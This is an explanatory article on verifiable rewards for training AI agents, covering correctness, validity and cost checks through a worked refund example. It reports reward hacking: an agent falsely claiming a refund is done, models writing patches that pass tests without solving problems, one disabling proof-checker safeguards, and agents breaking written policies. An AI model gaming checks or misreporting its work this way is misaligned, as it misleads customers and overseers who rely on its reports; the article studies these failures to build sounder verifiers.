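# Automatically verifiable rewards for AI agents: correctness, validity and computational cost

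## How an agent learns from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When a program computes the score, with no person judging the individual attempt, the score is called a verifiable reward and the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers of language models first used RLVR mainly on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. They now also use it on agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading the results. An agent's reward usually has three parts, which measure whether the agent completed the task correctly, whether each step obeyed the rules, and how much computation the attempt used.

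### A refund task and four attempts at it

Suppose an online shop is training a customer service agent, and the agent receives a request to refund order 1182 to the card that paid for it. The reference solution has three tool calls. `find_customer(email)` looks up the customer, `get_order(order_id)` returns the order with its payment details, and `issue_refund(order_id, method)` sends the money back by the chosen method. Here are four attempts by the same model.

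| Run | What the agent does | Tool calls | Order status afterwards | Money back on the card? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Makes the three reference calls correctly | 3 | refunded | yes |
| B | Makes the same three calls plus six repeated lookups | 9 | refunded | yes |
| C | Makes no call and tells the customer the refund is done | 0 | paid | no |
| D | Makes three calls but sets the method to store credit | 3 | refunded | no |

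Each row is a run, one complete attempt from the request to the final answer (papers also call this a "trajectory" or "rollout"). A step is one action within a run, usually one tool call. The policy is the model under training, which gives each possible next action a probability. Because the agent draws its actions at random from those probabilities, one policy can produce all four runs.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) represents a run as an alternating sequence $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$, in which $o_0$ is the request, each $a_t$ is something the agent writes and each later $o_t$ is what the tools return. Training changes only how the agent chooses the $a_t$, not the tool results, which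 come from the shop's database.

This back-and-forth distinguishes agent training from earlier reinforcement learning on language models, in which the model wrote one response to one prompt and the episode ended. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also divides an agent's actions into text, which doesn't change the outside world, and structured actions such as tool calls, which can fetch information or change something. Run C contains only text, so it left the shop's records unchanged, regardless of what the customer read.

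A verifier is a program, or sometimes a model, that checks a run or a step and returns a score. An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end, for the result of the whole run, and a step-level reward is a score for a single step.

### One training update

Many RLVR systems learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An update starts by sampling several runs of the same task from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) drew 16. The refund example has four. The verifier then scores every run, and the training code turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage, a measure of how much better that run did than the group as a whole:

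$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If an error-free verifier scores a run 1 when the money is back on the card and 0 otherwise, runs A and B score 1 and runs C and D score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. The update raises the probability of the tokens the agent wrote in A and B and lowers the probability of those it wrote in C and D.

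With an outcome reward, every token in a run has the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces run B's six useless lookups as strongly as its refund call. It also discourages run D's two correct lookups along with its mistake, but run A contains the same two lookups and has a positive advantage, so the effects on the lookups roughly cancel and the update mostly changes the choice of refund method. Comparing whole runs can thus teach the agent about a single step if the group includes runs that differ mainly at that step.

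GRPO also limits how far one batch of runs can move the policy. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's new probability to its probability when the agent wrote it, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token from run A has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit in the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. The agent then attempts more tasks with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeekMath* compared two simpler methods that train on correct answers, one sampling from the original model and the other from the current policy. They did about equally well early on, but sampling from the current policy did clearly better later.

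If all four runs had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group. (*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives a version of the formula with a small constant in the denominator, which also prevents division by zero.) Task builders take this into account. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks, for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. Several said that an agent should succeed at a useful task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

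### What RLVR replaced

The earlier standard was reinforcement learning from human feedback. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, people compare responses, and a second language model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. The textbook calls such a signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimize for it too strongly.

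*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, introduced the name RLVR. Its researchers kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. The 29,946 training prompts included about 15,000 mathematics problems with known answers and about 15,000 instructions with constraints that a program could check. RLVR raised the smaller of two models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The larger model's accuracy stayed at 93.5%. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's made results noisier and, on GSM8K, worse. *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods, some of which had already used answer checks or the results of running code for training.

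*DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach famous in January 2025. The company trained a model named R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and another, weighted equally, for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quoted a researcher who said that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to that point might have drawn on R1.

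DeepSeek used RLVR instead of learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to score well on reward models without doing the tasks well, and because retraining those models took a lot of computing. The full R1 model still learned from reward models on general requests, where no program could check the answer. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because it had found that using them for longer could also lead the policy to exploit them.

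### Correctness, validity and cost

For an agent, the general form of the reward is correctness plus validity minus cost:

$$R(\text{run}) = C(\text{run}) + w\,V(\text{run}) - \lambda\,K(\text{run})$$

$C$ is the score for the result. $V$ is the score on the validity checks, which are rules a step must satisfy whether or not it helps the task, such as that a call must be well formed or permitted. $K$ is the run's use of tokens, tool calls, time or money. The designer chooses $w$, the weight of $V$ relative to $C$, and $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of $K$.

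Scoring the refund runs takes more than one of these terms. Only the cost term separates A from B, since both refund the card with permitted, well-formed calls. A and D both use three calls, and "store credit" is a well-formed value for the method, so the correctness term has to separate them. Run C makes no calls, so it breaks no rule about calls and has almost no computational cost. Without the correctness term, it could easily score highest of the four.

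R1-Zero's reward scored correctness and validity but not the amount of computation. Agent rewards from 2026 tend to include all three. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) score how many of the reference calls the agent made in a permissible order, whether each call was well formed and ran without error, and how far the number of calls exceeded a budget. They add separate terms for choosing the right tools and the right argument values. They included the budget because a reward that only counts matched reference calls encourages an agent to make extra calls that might match. The reward in *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims, combines a right-or-wrong score for the answer with penalties for malformed tool calls and excessive length, and adds a term that favours correct runs with few calls.

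### What "without human labels" means

Automatic checks grade the runs, so people don't have to. R1-Zero's training used 512 outputs per update over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million outputs, far more than DeepSeek could have paid people to read carefully. But the checks replace only the grading. A person or a model still has to write the reference answers, tests, rules and penalties. In the refund task, a person decided that the card mattered, wrote three reference calls, and would have to choose the penalty for a repeated lookup.

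*DeepSeek-R1* presents its method as needing no human-labelled reasoning, but its accuracy reward relies on known answers and prepared test cases. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), on agents for Atlassian's workplace software, the developers designed a reward by hand for each scenario, typically adding 0.10 for each argument that matches the reference and, in one scenario, deducting 0.25 if the agent never creates the item it should. Barber and Denain's interviewees said one training task, including its grader, usually costs $200 to $2,000, and one founder said making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

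Models can do some of this writing. Abdelaziz and colleagues built about 13,000 training examples "without manual annotation", most of them by having a teacher model hold conversations with live tool servers. They then replayed each conversation on a freshly reset server and discarded those with an error rate above 30%. The error rate counts malformed and failed calls, so a call that runs cleanly but does the wrong thing, like run D's refund, would pass, and the agent would learn from a faulty reference. Automatic rewards shift human effort from judging runs to writing tasks, and a mistake in a task affects every run the verifier scores.

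### When the verifier is wrong

The true reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of what was wanted. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for it. For the refund task, an obvious proxy is a reward of 1 if the order status is "refunded" and 0 if not. A verifier that checks this status accepts run D, where the customer has store credit instead of money on the card. Run D is a false positive, which is a wrong result that the verifier accepts.

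A stricter verifier might demand exactly the three reference calls and nothing else. It catches run D, but it also rejects run B, which did what the customer asked. Run B is then a false negative, a right result that the verifier rejects. The advantages come out as follows (with the standard deviation taken over the four runs):

| Run | True reward | Advantage | Status check | Advantage | Exact-call check | Advantage |
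| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the status check, run D's advantage rises from −1 to +0.58, matching the two correct runs, so the update makes store-credit refunds more likely. Under the exact-call check, the update penalizes a correct but wasteful refund as much as a false report that the refund is done.

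Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the share of wrong results that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of right results that it rejects. In this example, the status check accepts one of the two wrong runs, so its false positive rate is 50%. The rate varies widely among real verifiers. They also point out that the designer chooses what counts as the true reward. A designer who wanted to reward correct refunds only from efficient runs would not count the rejection of run B as an error.

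Errors in a check matter more to training when the agent can cause them. If a database fault made the status check accept one failed run in fifty at random, the agent could not cause those errors. In run D it can, because it chooses the refund method. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and they note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

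Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls. Suppose an agent first produces run A 60% of the time and run C 40% of the time, averaging 0.6 on both the status check and the true reward. Later it produces A and D half the time each. Its average on the status check has risen to 1.0, but its average true reward has dropped to 0.5. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) traces this to the training objective, which depends only on how often the verifier accepts a response, not on what share of the accepted responses are right.

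Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward, as happens with the two refund policies. Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal value, and its policy is a list of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is not hackable, because no list of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms, but a lower true reward.

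Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can mix their actions with any probabilities, as language models do, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Hackable means that some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The theorem doesn't show that training will actually move from one to the other, which is why they call their definition conservative.

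## Checking whether the task was done correctly

The status check and the exact-call check are both correctness verifiers, but they give different results for runs B and D. Each examines only part of a run, and its mistakes depend largely on which part it examines. Developers commonly use six kinds of correctness verifier.

| Verifier | Input | Procedure | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
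| Answer matching | Final answer and a reference answer | Tests whether the two are equivalent | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | Code the agent wrote | Runs the code on chosen inputs | Accepts code that fails on other inputs |
| Final-state comparison | Database or files after the run | Compares chosen fields with expected values | Misses a mistake in a field it doesn't compare |
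| Reference-call matching | Agent's tool calls and reference calls | Counts matching tools and arguments | Gives a wrong run nearly full credit |
| Proof checking | Formal statement and its proof | Checks every logical step | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement |
| Model as judge | Request and response, often with a reference | Asks a language model for a verdict | Accepts a plausible wrong answer |

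### Answer matching

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the agent's text, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals a reference. This works well for questions whose answer is a number or a formula, but poorly for the refund task, where the final answer is a message to the customer. Run C's message says the refund is done, and run A's would say the same.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on model answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. They compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, which closely matched human verdicts on 1,000 examples. The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was above 99%. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accepted, averaged 86%, so about one right answer in seven scored 0. (Gupta and Joshi report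 the study's average recall as a range of 86% to 93%.) Recall was 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder training set, and below 60% on general science questions. It was also lower for answers from stronger models, because these models solve problems with more complicated answers.

Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, because a correct answer can be written in many forms and the key usually lists only one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the key lists 1/3. A programmer can add a rule for fractions, and another to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", but will not anticipate every equivalent form. A wrong answer seldom matches the key.

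Many of the correct answers that checkers reject differ only trivially from the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores came from different settings of the same library, which disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In that library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and adding a full stop often caused an accepted answer to be rejected. These percentages are not error rates on real answers, because models don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions, but they show that the same answers can earn quite different rewards under two settings of one program.

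Xin also separated wrong verdicts from missing ones. One of the four configurations gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, mostly because it could not parse them, but accepted the rest. If the training code scores a crash as 0, the agent receives the same reward as for a wrong answer.

That configuration also had the audit's clearest false positive. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. For example, such a checker would accept order number 11821 when the correct one was 11820.

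### Unit tests

For programming tasks, the verifier runs the agent's code. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each problem comes with two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. The second group already passes and is run again afterwards to check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent succeeds only if all the tests pass.

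Tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. They run a program on only a few of its possible inputs, so they miss mistakes that affect only the others. They reject a correct program only if they require something the task didn't ask for.

To measure how much, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by writing patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the reference fix and counted only patches that behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted such a patch, and with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8% did. One patch should have set security variables for database connections but set them only for the file names used in the test. (The first version of the paper put the lower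 figure at 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi still cite 28.5%. Rajan corrected it after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted had passed only with the real fix.)

These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. The attacker saw the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without those 30 lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate dropped to 32.0%. Some of the patches may also be valid alternatives to the reference fix. Counting only patches that behave differently from the reference on an input mentioned in the problem description gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

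Agents get wrong code past the tests less often when they haven't been told to cheat. Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests but differed textually from the reference fixes. A model reviewer used the results of running the patches and judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, a stricter review confirmed that 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were wrong.

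Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review by software engineers of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails with an import error. Because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble solving, over-strict tests are likely to be more common in the sample than in the benchmark as a whole. Even so, the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500.

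Whether a test suite wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects programs depends on how it was written, and adding tests can replace one error with the other. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

### Comparing the final state

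When an agent changes records or files, a program can inspect the result. The verifier resets the database before the run and compares it with the expected result afterwards. In the refund task, the status check compares only one field, so it accepts run D. Adding the refund method to the comparison makes the check reject that run. Run B passes either way because repeated lookups don't change the database. A run that reaches the right state by a route the designer didn't consider also passes.

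A grader's typical error is to leave a field that matters unchecked. Rajan looked for this error in 40 scientific tasks by corrupting the reference solutions' output files (scaling numbers, shuffling rows, deleting values) and running each task's grader on the result. Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong output. Four accepted outputs that were wrong by more than the stated precision, and one checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. That last grader still gave the full reward after Rajan replaced the locations of the optimum, which the task had asked for, with "not a number". Attacks by language models had exposed none of these five faults.

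A designer could instead compare the whole database with the one the reference solution produces. This would catch an agent that refunded the right order but also cancelled another. However, it would reject a correct run because a timestamp differed, unless the comparison ignored such fields. It also can't distinguish a correct run from inaction when the database should stay unchanged. If the shop's rules forbade the refund, an agent that checked the order and explained the refusal would leave the same database as one that did nothing.

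### Matching against reference calls

Some verifiers compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list instead of checking the result. The exact-call check requires the calls to match the list exactly. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a graded version, and *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still uses a reward of this type.

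Let $G$ be the set of reference calls and $P$ the agent's calls. The first part of the *ToolRL* score compares the set of tool names in the reference, $N_G$, with the set of tool names the agent used, $N_P$:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

The verifier then pairs each reference call $G_j$ with one of the agent's calls, $P_j$. The second part compares the names of their parameters, and the third counts the parameters whose values are equal:

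$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K_j \cap L_j|}{|K_j \cup L_j|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in K_j} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

Here $K_j$ is the set of parameter names in the reference call $G_j$, $L_j$ is the set in the agent's call $P_j$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two values match and 0 otherwise. A reference call without a partner earns nothing. Of all possible pairings, the verifier uses the one with the highest total, $R_{\max}$. The largest possible total is one point for the tool names, one for each reference call and one for each reference parameter:

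$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{j} |K_j|$$

Finally, the verifier rescales the total to lie between −3 and 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

The refund task has three reference calls with one, one and two parameters, so $S_{\max} = 1 + 3 + 4 = 8$. Qian and colleagues apply the score to one turn at a time, using that turn's reference calls. Applied to all the calls in a run, it gives these results:

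| Run | Tool names (max. 1) | Parameter names (max. 3) | Values (max. 4) | Total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2.25 |

Run D has one wrong value and loses one point of eight, although that value sent the refund to the wrong place. The longer the reference solution, the less such a mistake lowers the score. With ten reference calls of two parameters each, one wrong value would still leave a score of 2.81.

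Run B earns the full score because $r_{\text{name}}$ compares sets, in which a repeated tool counts once, and the pairing ignores surplus calls. (If the six extra calls had gone to a fourth tool, $r_{\text{name}}$ would have dropped to 3/4 and the score to 2.81.) Ignoring surplus calls is harmless when they are lookups, but an agent that refunded the same amount twice, first to the card and then as store credit, would also score 3.

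The score can also rank a correct run below a wrong one. The customer's request already contains the order number, so an agent could skip `find_customer`, look up the order and refund the card. That run is correct unless the shop requires the customer lookup. It gets 2/3 of a point for tool names, 2 for parameter names and 3 for values, for a score of 1.25, one point less than run D. This verifier measures how closely the agent followed the reference calls, which describe one way of doing the task, whether a person or a teacher model wrote them.

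### Checking formal proofs

In mathematics, an agent can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose core program, the kernel, checks every logical step. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement. But someone had to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check the translation because it has no access to the original problem.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. They proved that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The other findings include false alarms, and several versions contain the same problems, so the total can't be used to calculate an error rate.

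Their examples show how a translation can change a problem. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with a subtraction can change its meaning without warning. One benchmark problem assumed that no number below $N$ was a period of a certain sequence, but under the formal definition 0 always counts as a period. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so anything followed from it and the proof was trivial. Other translations kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when equality holds. With such faults, an agent can earn the reward by solving an easier problem than the intended one. A translation can also produce a false theorem, which no agent can prove.

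The refund task could have the same fault. If the formal statement were that the order's status is "refunded" after the run, a flawless proof could certify run D.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success when the kernel had not fully checked a proof. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but in one of Rajan's attacks on a different benchmark, a model still got a proof accepted by switching off part of the kernel's checking.

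### Using a model as judge

Many requests have no answer key, test or database to check the response against, so a language model has to judge it. The model can sometimes write a program to check part of the response. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a model extract the strict requirements from an instruction, such as a length limit, then write and run a short Python check for each. On a benchmark for choosing which of two responses better follows an instruction, their system was correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% without this component.

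When the model has to judge correctness itself, it usually accepts too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report results from Cai and colleagues' study on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. At the language model's error rates, if half of an agent's answers were wrong, about 29% of the answers the model accepted would be wrong.

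In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer two explanations for why language models misjudge solutions. The models learn mostly from correct or nearly correct solutions, so plausible but flawed ones easily mislead them, and they can't reliably check calculations or facts without tools. The paper's judge works through a solution forwards and then backwards, running Python code when needed. When it picked the best of 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, 79.0% of its picks were correct, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary reasoning model of the same size.

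Judges also accept responses with no content, so plausibility can't be the whole explanation. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers replaced answers with single symbols or with stock phrases that often open a line of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Not every model judge is lenient, however. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

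A common compromise is to run the rule-based checker first and use a model to recheck only the answers it rejects. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about three percentage points while precision stayed above 98%. The model can accept correct answers written in an unusual form, but it may also accept any wrong answer that the rules rejected.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

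A verifier can give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, or it can give partial credit, as the *ToolRL* score does. Partial credit helps most when the agent rarely succeeds, because a group of runs that all score 0 provides no training signal for GRPO. In a group of three runs like C and one like D, the *ToolRL* score is still higher for the run like D, so the agent learns to use the tools.

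The agent may also learn to give store credit. For runs A to D, the *ToolRL* scores produce advantages of +0.67 for A and B, −1.72 for C and +0.37 for D, so the update reinforces D's wrong refund. With only A, B and D in the group, D's advantage would be −1.41. A partly correct run's advantage depends on the other runs in its group, so partial credit keeps rewarding D's mistake until the agent has mostly stopped producing worse runs.

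Qian and colleagues argue that scoring tools, parameters and values separately makes learning more stable and effective, and a later comparison gives this some support. In *ToolSample*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with *ToolRL* and with Tool-N1, which uses an all-or-nothing reward. On a standard test of tool calling, *ToolRL* reached 56.96% and Tool-N1 53.91%. Tool-N1 was better at recognizing when none of the available tools fitted the request (77.85% against 75.87%). These are two complete training methods, so the form of the reward may not explain the whole difference.

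Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that all-or-nothing checks of mathematical reasoning give too little credit to partly correct and alternative answers. However, Cai and colleagues write that many developers reduce rewards to 0 or 1 to give the agent fewer ways to exploit the verifier, and accept more false negatives as a result.

The choice also depends on whether completing part of the task is useful on its own. Peng and colleagues average the results of their checks, which is reasonable when a response that meets three of four requirements is better than one that meets two. Averaging would be a poor way to score SWE-bench Verified, because the second group of tests already passes on the original code, so an agent that changed nothing would get credit for those tests. In the refund task, finding the customer and the order doesn't help the customer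 if the money never reaches their card.

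## Checking whether each step obeys the rules

A step can pass every validity check without helping the task, as run B's six repeated lookups do. A run can also break a rule and still pass a final-state comparison. This happens if the shop requires agents to identify the customer before refunding anything, and an agent refunds the card without calling `find_customer`.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which the agent must follow a written policy. Of the 239 retail runs that passed the benchmark's own scoring, 52 contained a change that broke the policy. In most of these 52, the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one "yes" counts as approval for every change the agent announced, about 24 runs still contain a violation.

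Validity checks add less where breaking a rule usually makes the final result wrong. On the benchmark's airline tasks, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) found violations in only 10 of 189 successful runs, because a forbidden booking change tends to leave the database in the wrong state. The share of successful runs with violations also depends on the model. In the earlier *NOMOS* experiments, a different model broke the airline policy in 17 of 98 passing runs.

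### Six layers of checks

A program can check a tool call in layers, and most layers need more information than the one before.

| Layer | Input besides the call | What it leaves unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output format | Grammar for tool calls | Whether the tool exists |
| Tool name | List of available tools | Whether the tool suits the task |
| Parameters and types | Each tool's parameter list | Whether the values are right |
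| Execution | The working tool and its data | Whether the call did what the customer wanted |
| Order of steps | Record of the run so far | Whether the policy allows the action once its turn comes |
| Permission | Rules, and facts about the customer and order | Anything the rules don't mention |

Checks of format, tool names and parameters need only the agent's text and the tool definitions, so they take little computation and are seldom wrong. However, a model can pass the format check and still get most of its calls wrong. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model before training it. All its outputs were valid JSON, the text format of most tool calls, but only 6.1% were the right calls. In one of the paper's examples, an untrained model called `qr_code_image_generator` when the tool's name was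 `qr_code_image`, and left out the image size. A name check would reject that call, but a parameter check would catch the missing size only if the tool's definition marks it as required.

Running the call catches mistakes that checking it against the definitions can't, such as a correctly formatted order number that belongs to no order. Run D's refund still passes this check.

Rules about order need a record of earlier steps. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One of their examples is

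$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

where $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some later step", so every search must eventually lead to a citation. No unfinished run can break this rule, because the citation may still come, and the program has to wait for the end of the run. The shop's rule about identifying the customer looks backwards instead. The program can apply it before the refund goes out.

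### Permission rules as executable policy

Yu and colleagues store each permission rule as a record of its type, the tools it guards, a condition that a program can evaluate, and the policy sentence it came from. Suppose that `issue_refund` also took an amount. A small rule list for the shop could then be:

| Type | Tool | Condition | Policy sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition | `issue_refund` | `customer_identified` | Identify the customer before refunding an order. |
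| Precondition | `issue_refund` | `customer_asked_for_refund` | Refund an order only at the customer's request. |
| Forbidden | `issue_refund` | `amount > price_paid` | Never refund more than the customer paid. |

A precondition blocks the tool until its condition is true, and a forbidden rule blocks the tool while its condition is true. The program checks these conditions using only tool results and the customer's messages. For example, the condition that the customer asked for a refund stays false if only the agent says so.

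Forbidden rules and preconditions behave differently when a fact is missing. If an agent never calls `get_order`, the program has no price to compare with the refund amount, so a rule that forbids refunds above the price paid lets any refund through. The precondition `amount <= price_paid` would block the refund until the agent had looked up the price. For this reason, Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

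Some conditions depend on what people meant in a conversation, which code can't easily establish. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a Python function to check dates, amounts and counts in the tool records, and a model to assign probabilities to the answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the user requested the action. The system counts an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

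Language models can also translate a written policy into rules, but the translations need checking. The model in *NOMOS* turned the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user. That included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Simple comparisons with the tool definitions showed that 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer had structural faults, meaning they couldn't work as written.

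A workable rule can still be wrong. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the fault by applying the rule to recorded runs. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that passed.

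### Hard gates

The designer has to decide how a detected violation affects the reward. A hard gate withholds the reward, or part of it, unless the check passes. Paprunia and colleagues give a reward of zero if the agent writes anything besides the JSON, even when the tool call is perfect. They had first tried a small deduction, but the models kept adding explanations. *Agent World Model* (2026) goes further and ends the run at the first malformed call, with a reward of −1.

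A gate can also be part of the correctness score. The *ToolRL* score adds up points for tool names, parameter names and values, so an agent can earn points for giving the right arguments to the wrong tool. For example, if the reference call is `get_order(1182)` and the agent calls `cancel_order(1182)`, with the same parameter name, it gets no point for the tool name but full points for the parameter name and value. The agent has cancelled an order it should have looked up, but it still earns two points out of three, which gives a score of +1 on the scale from −3 to 3.

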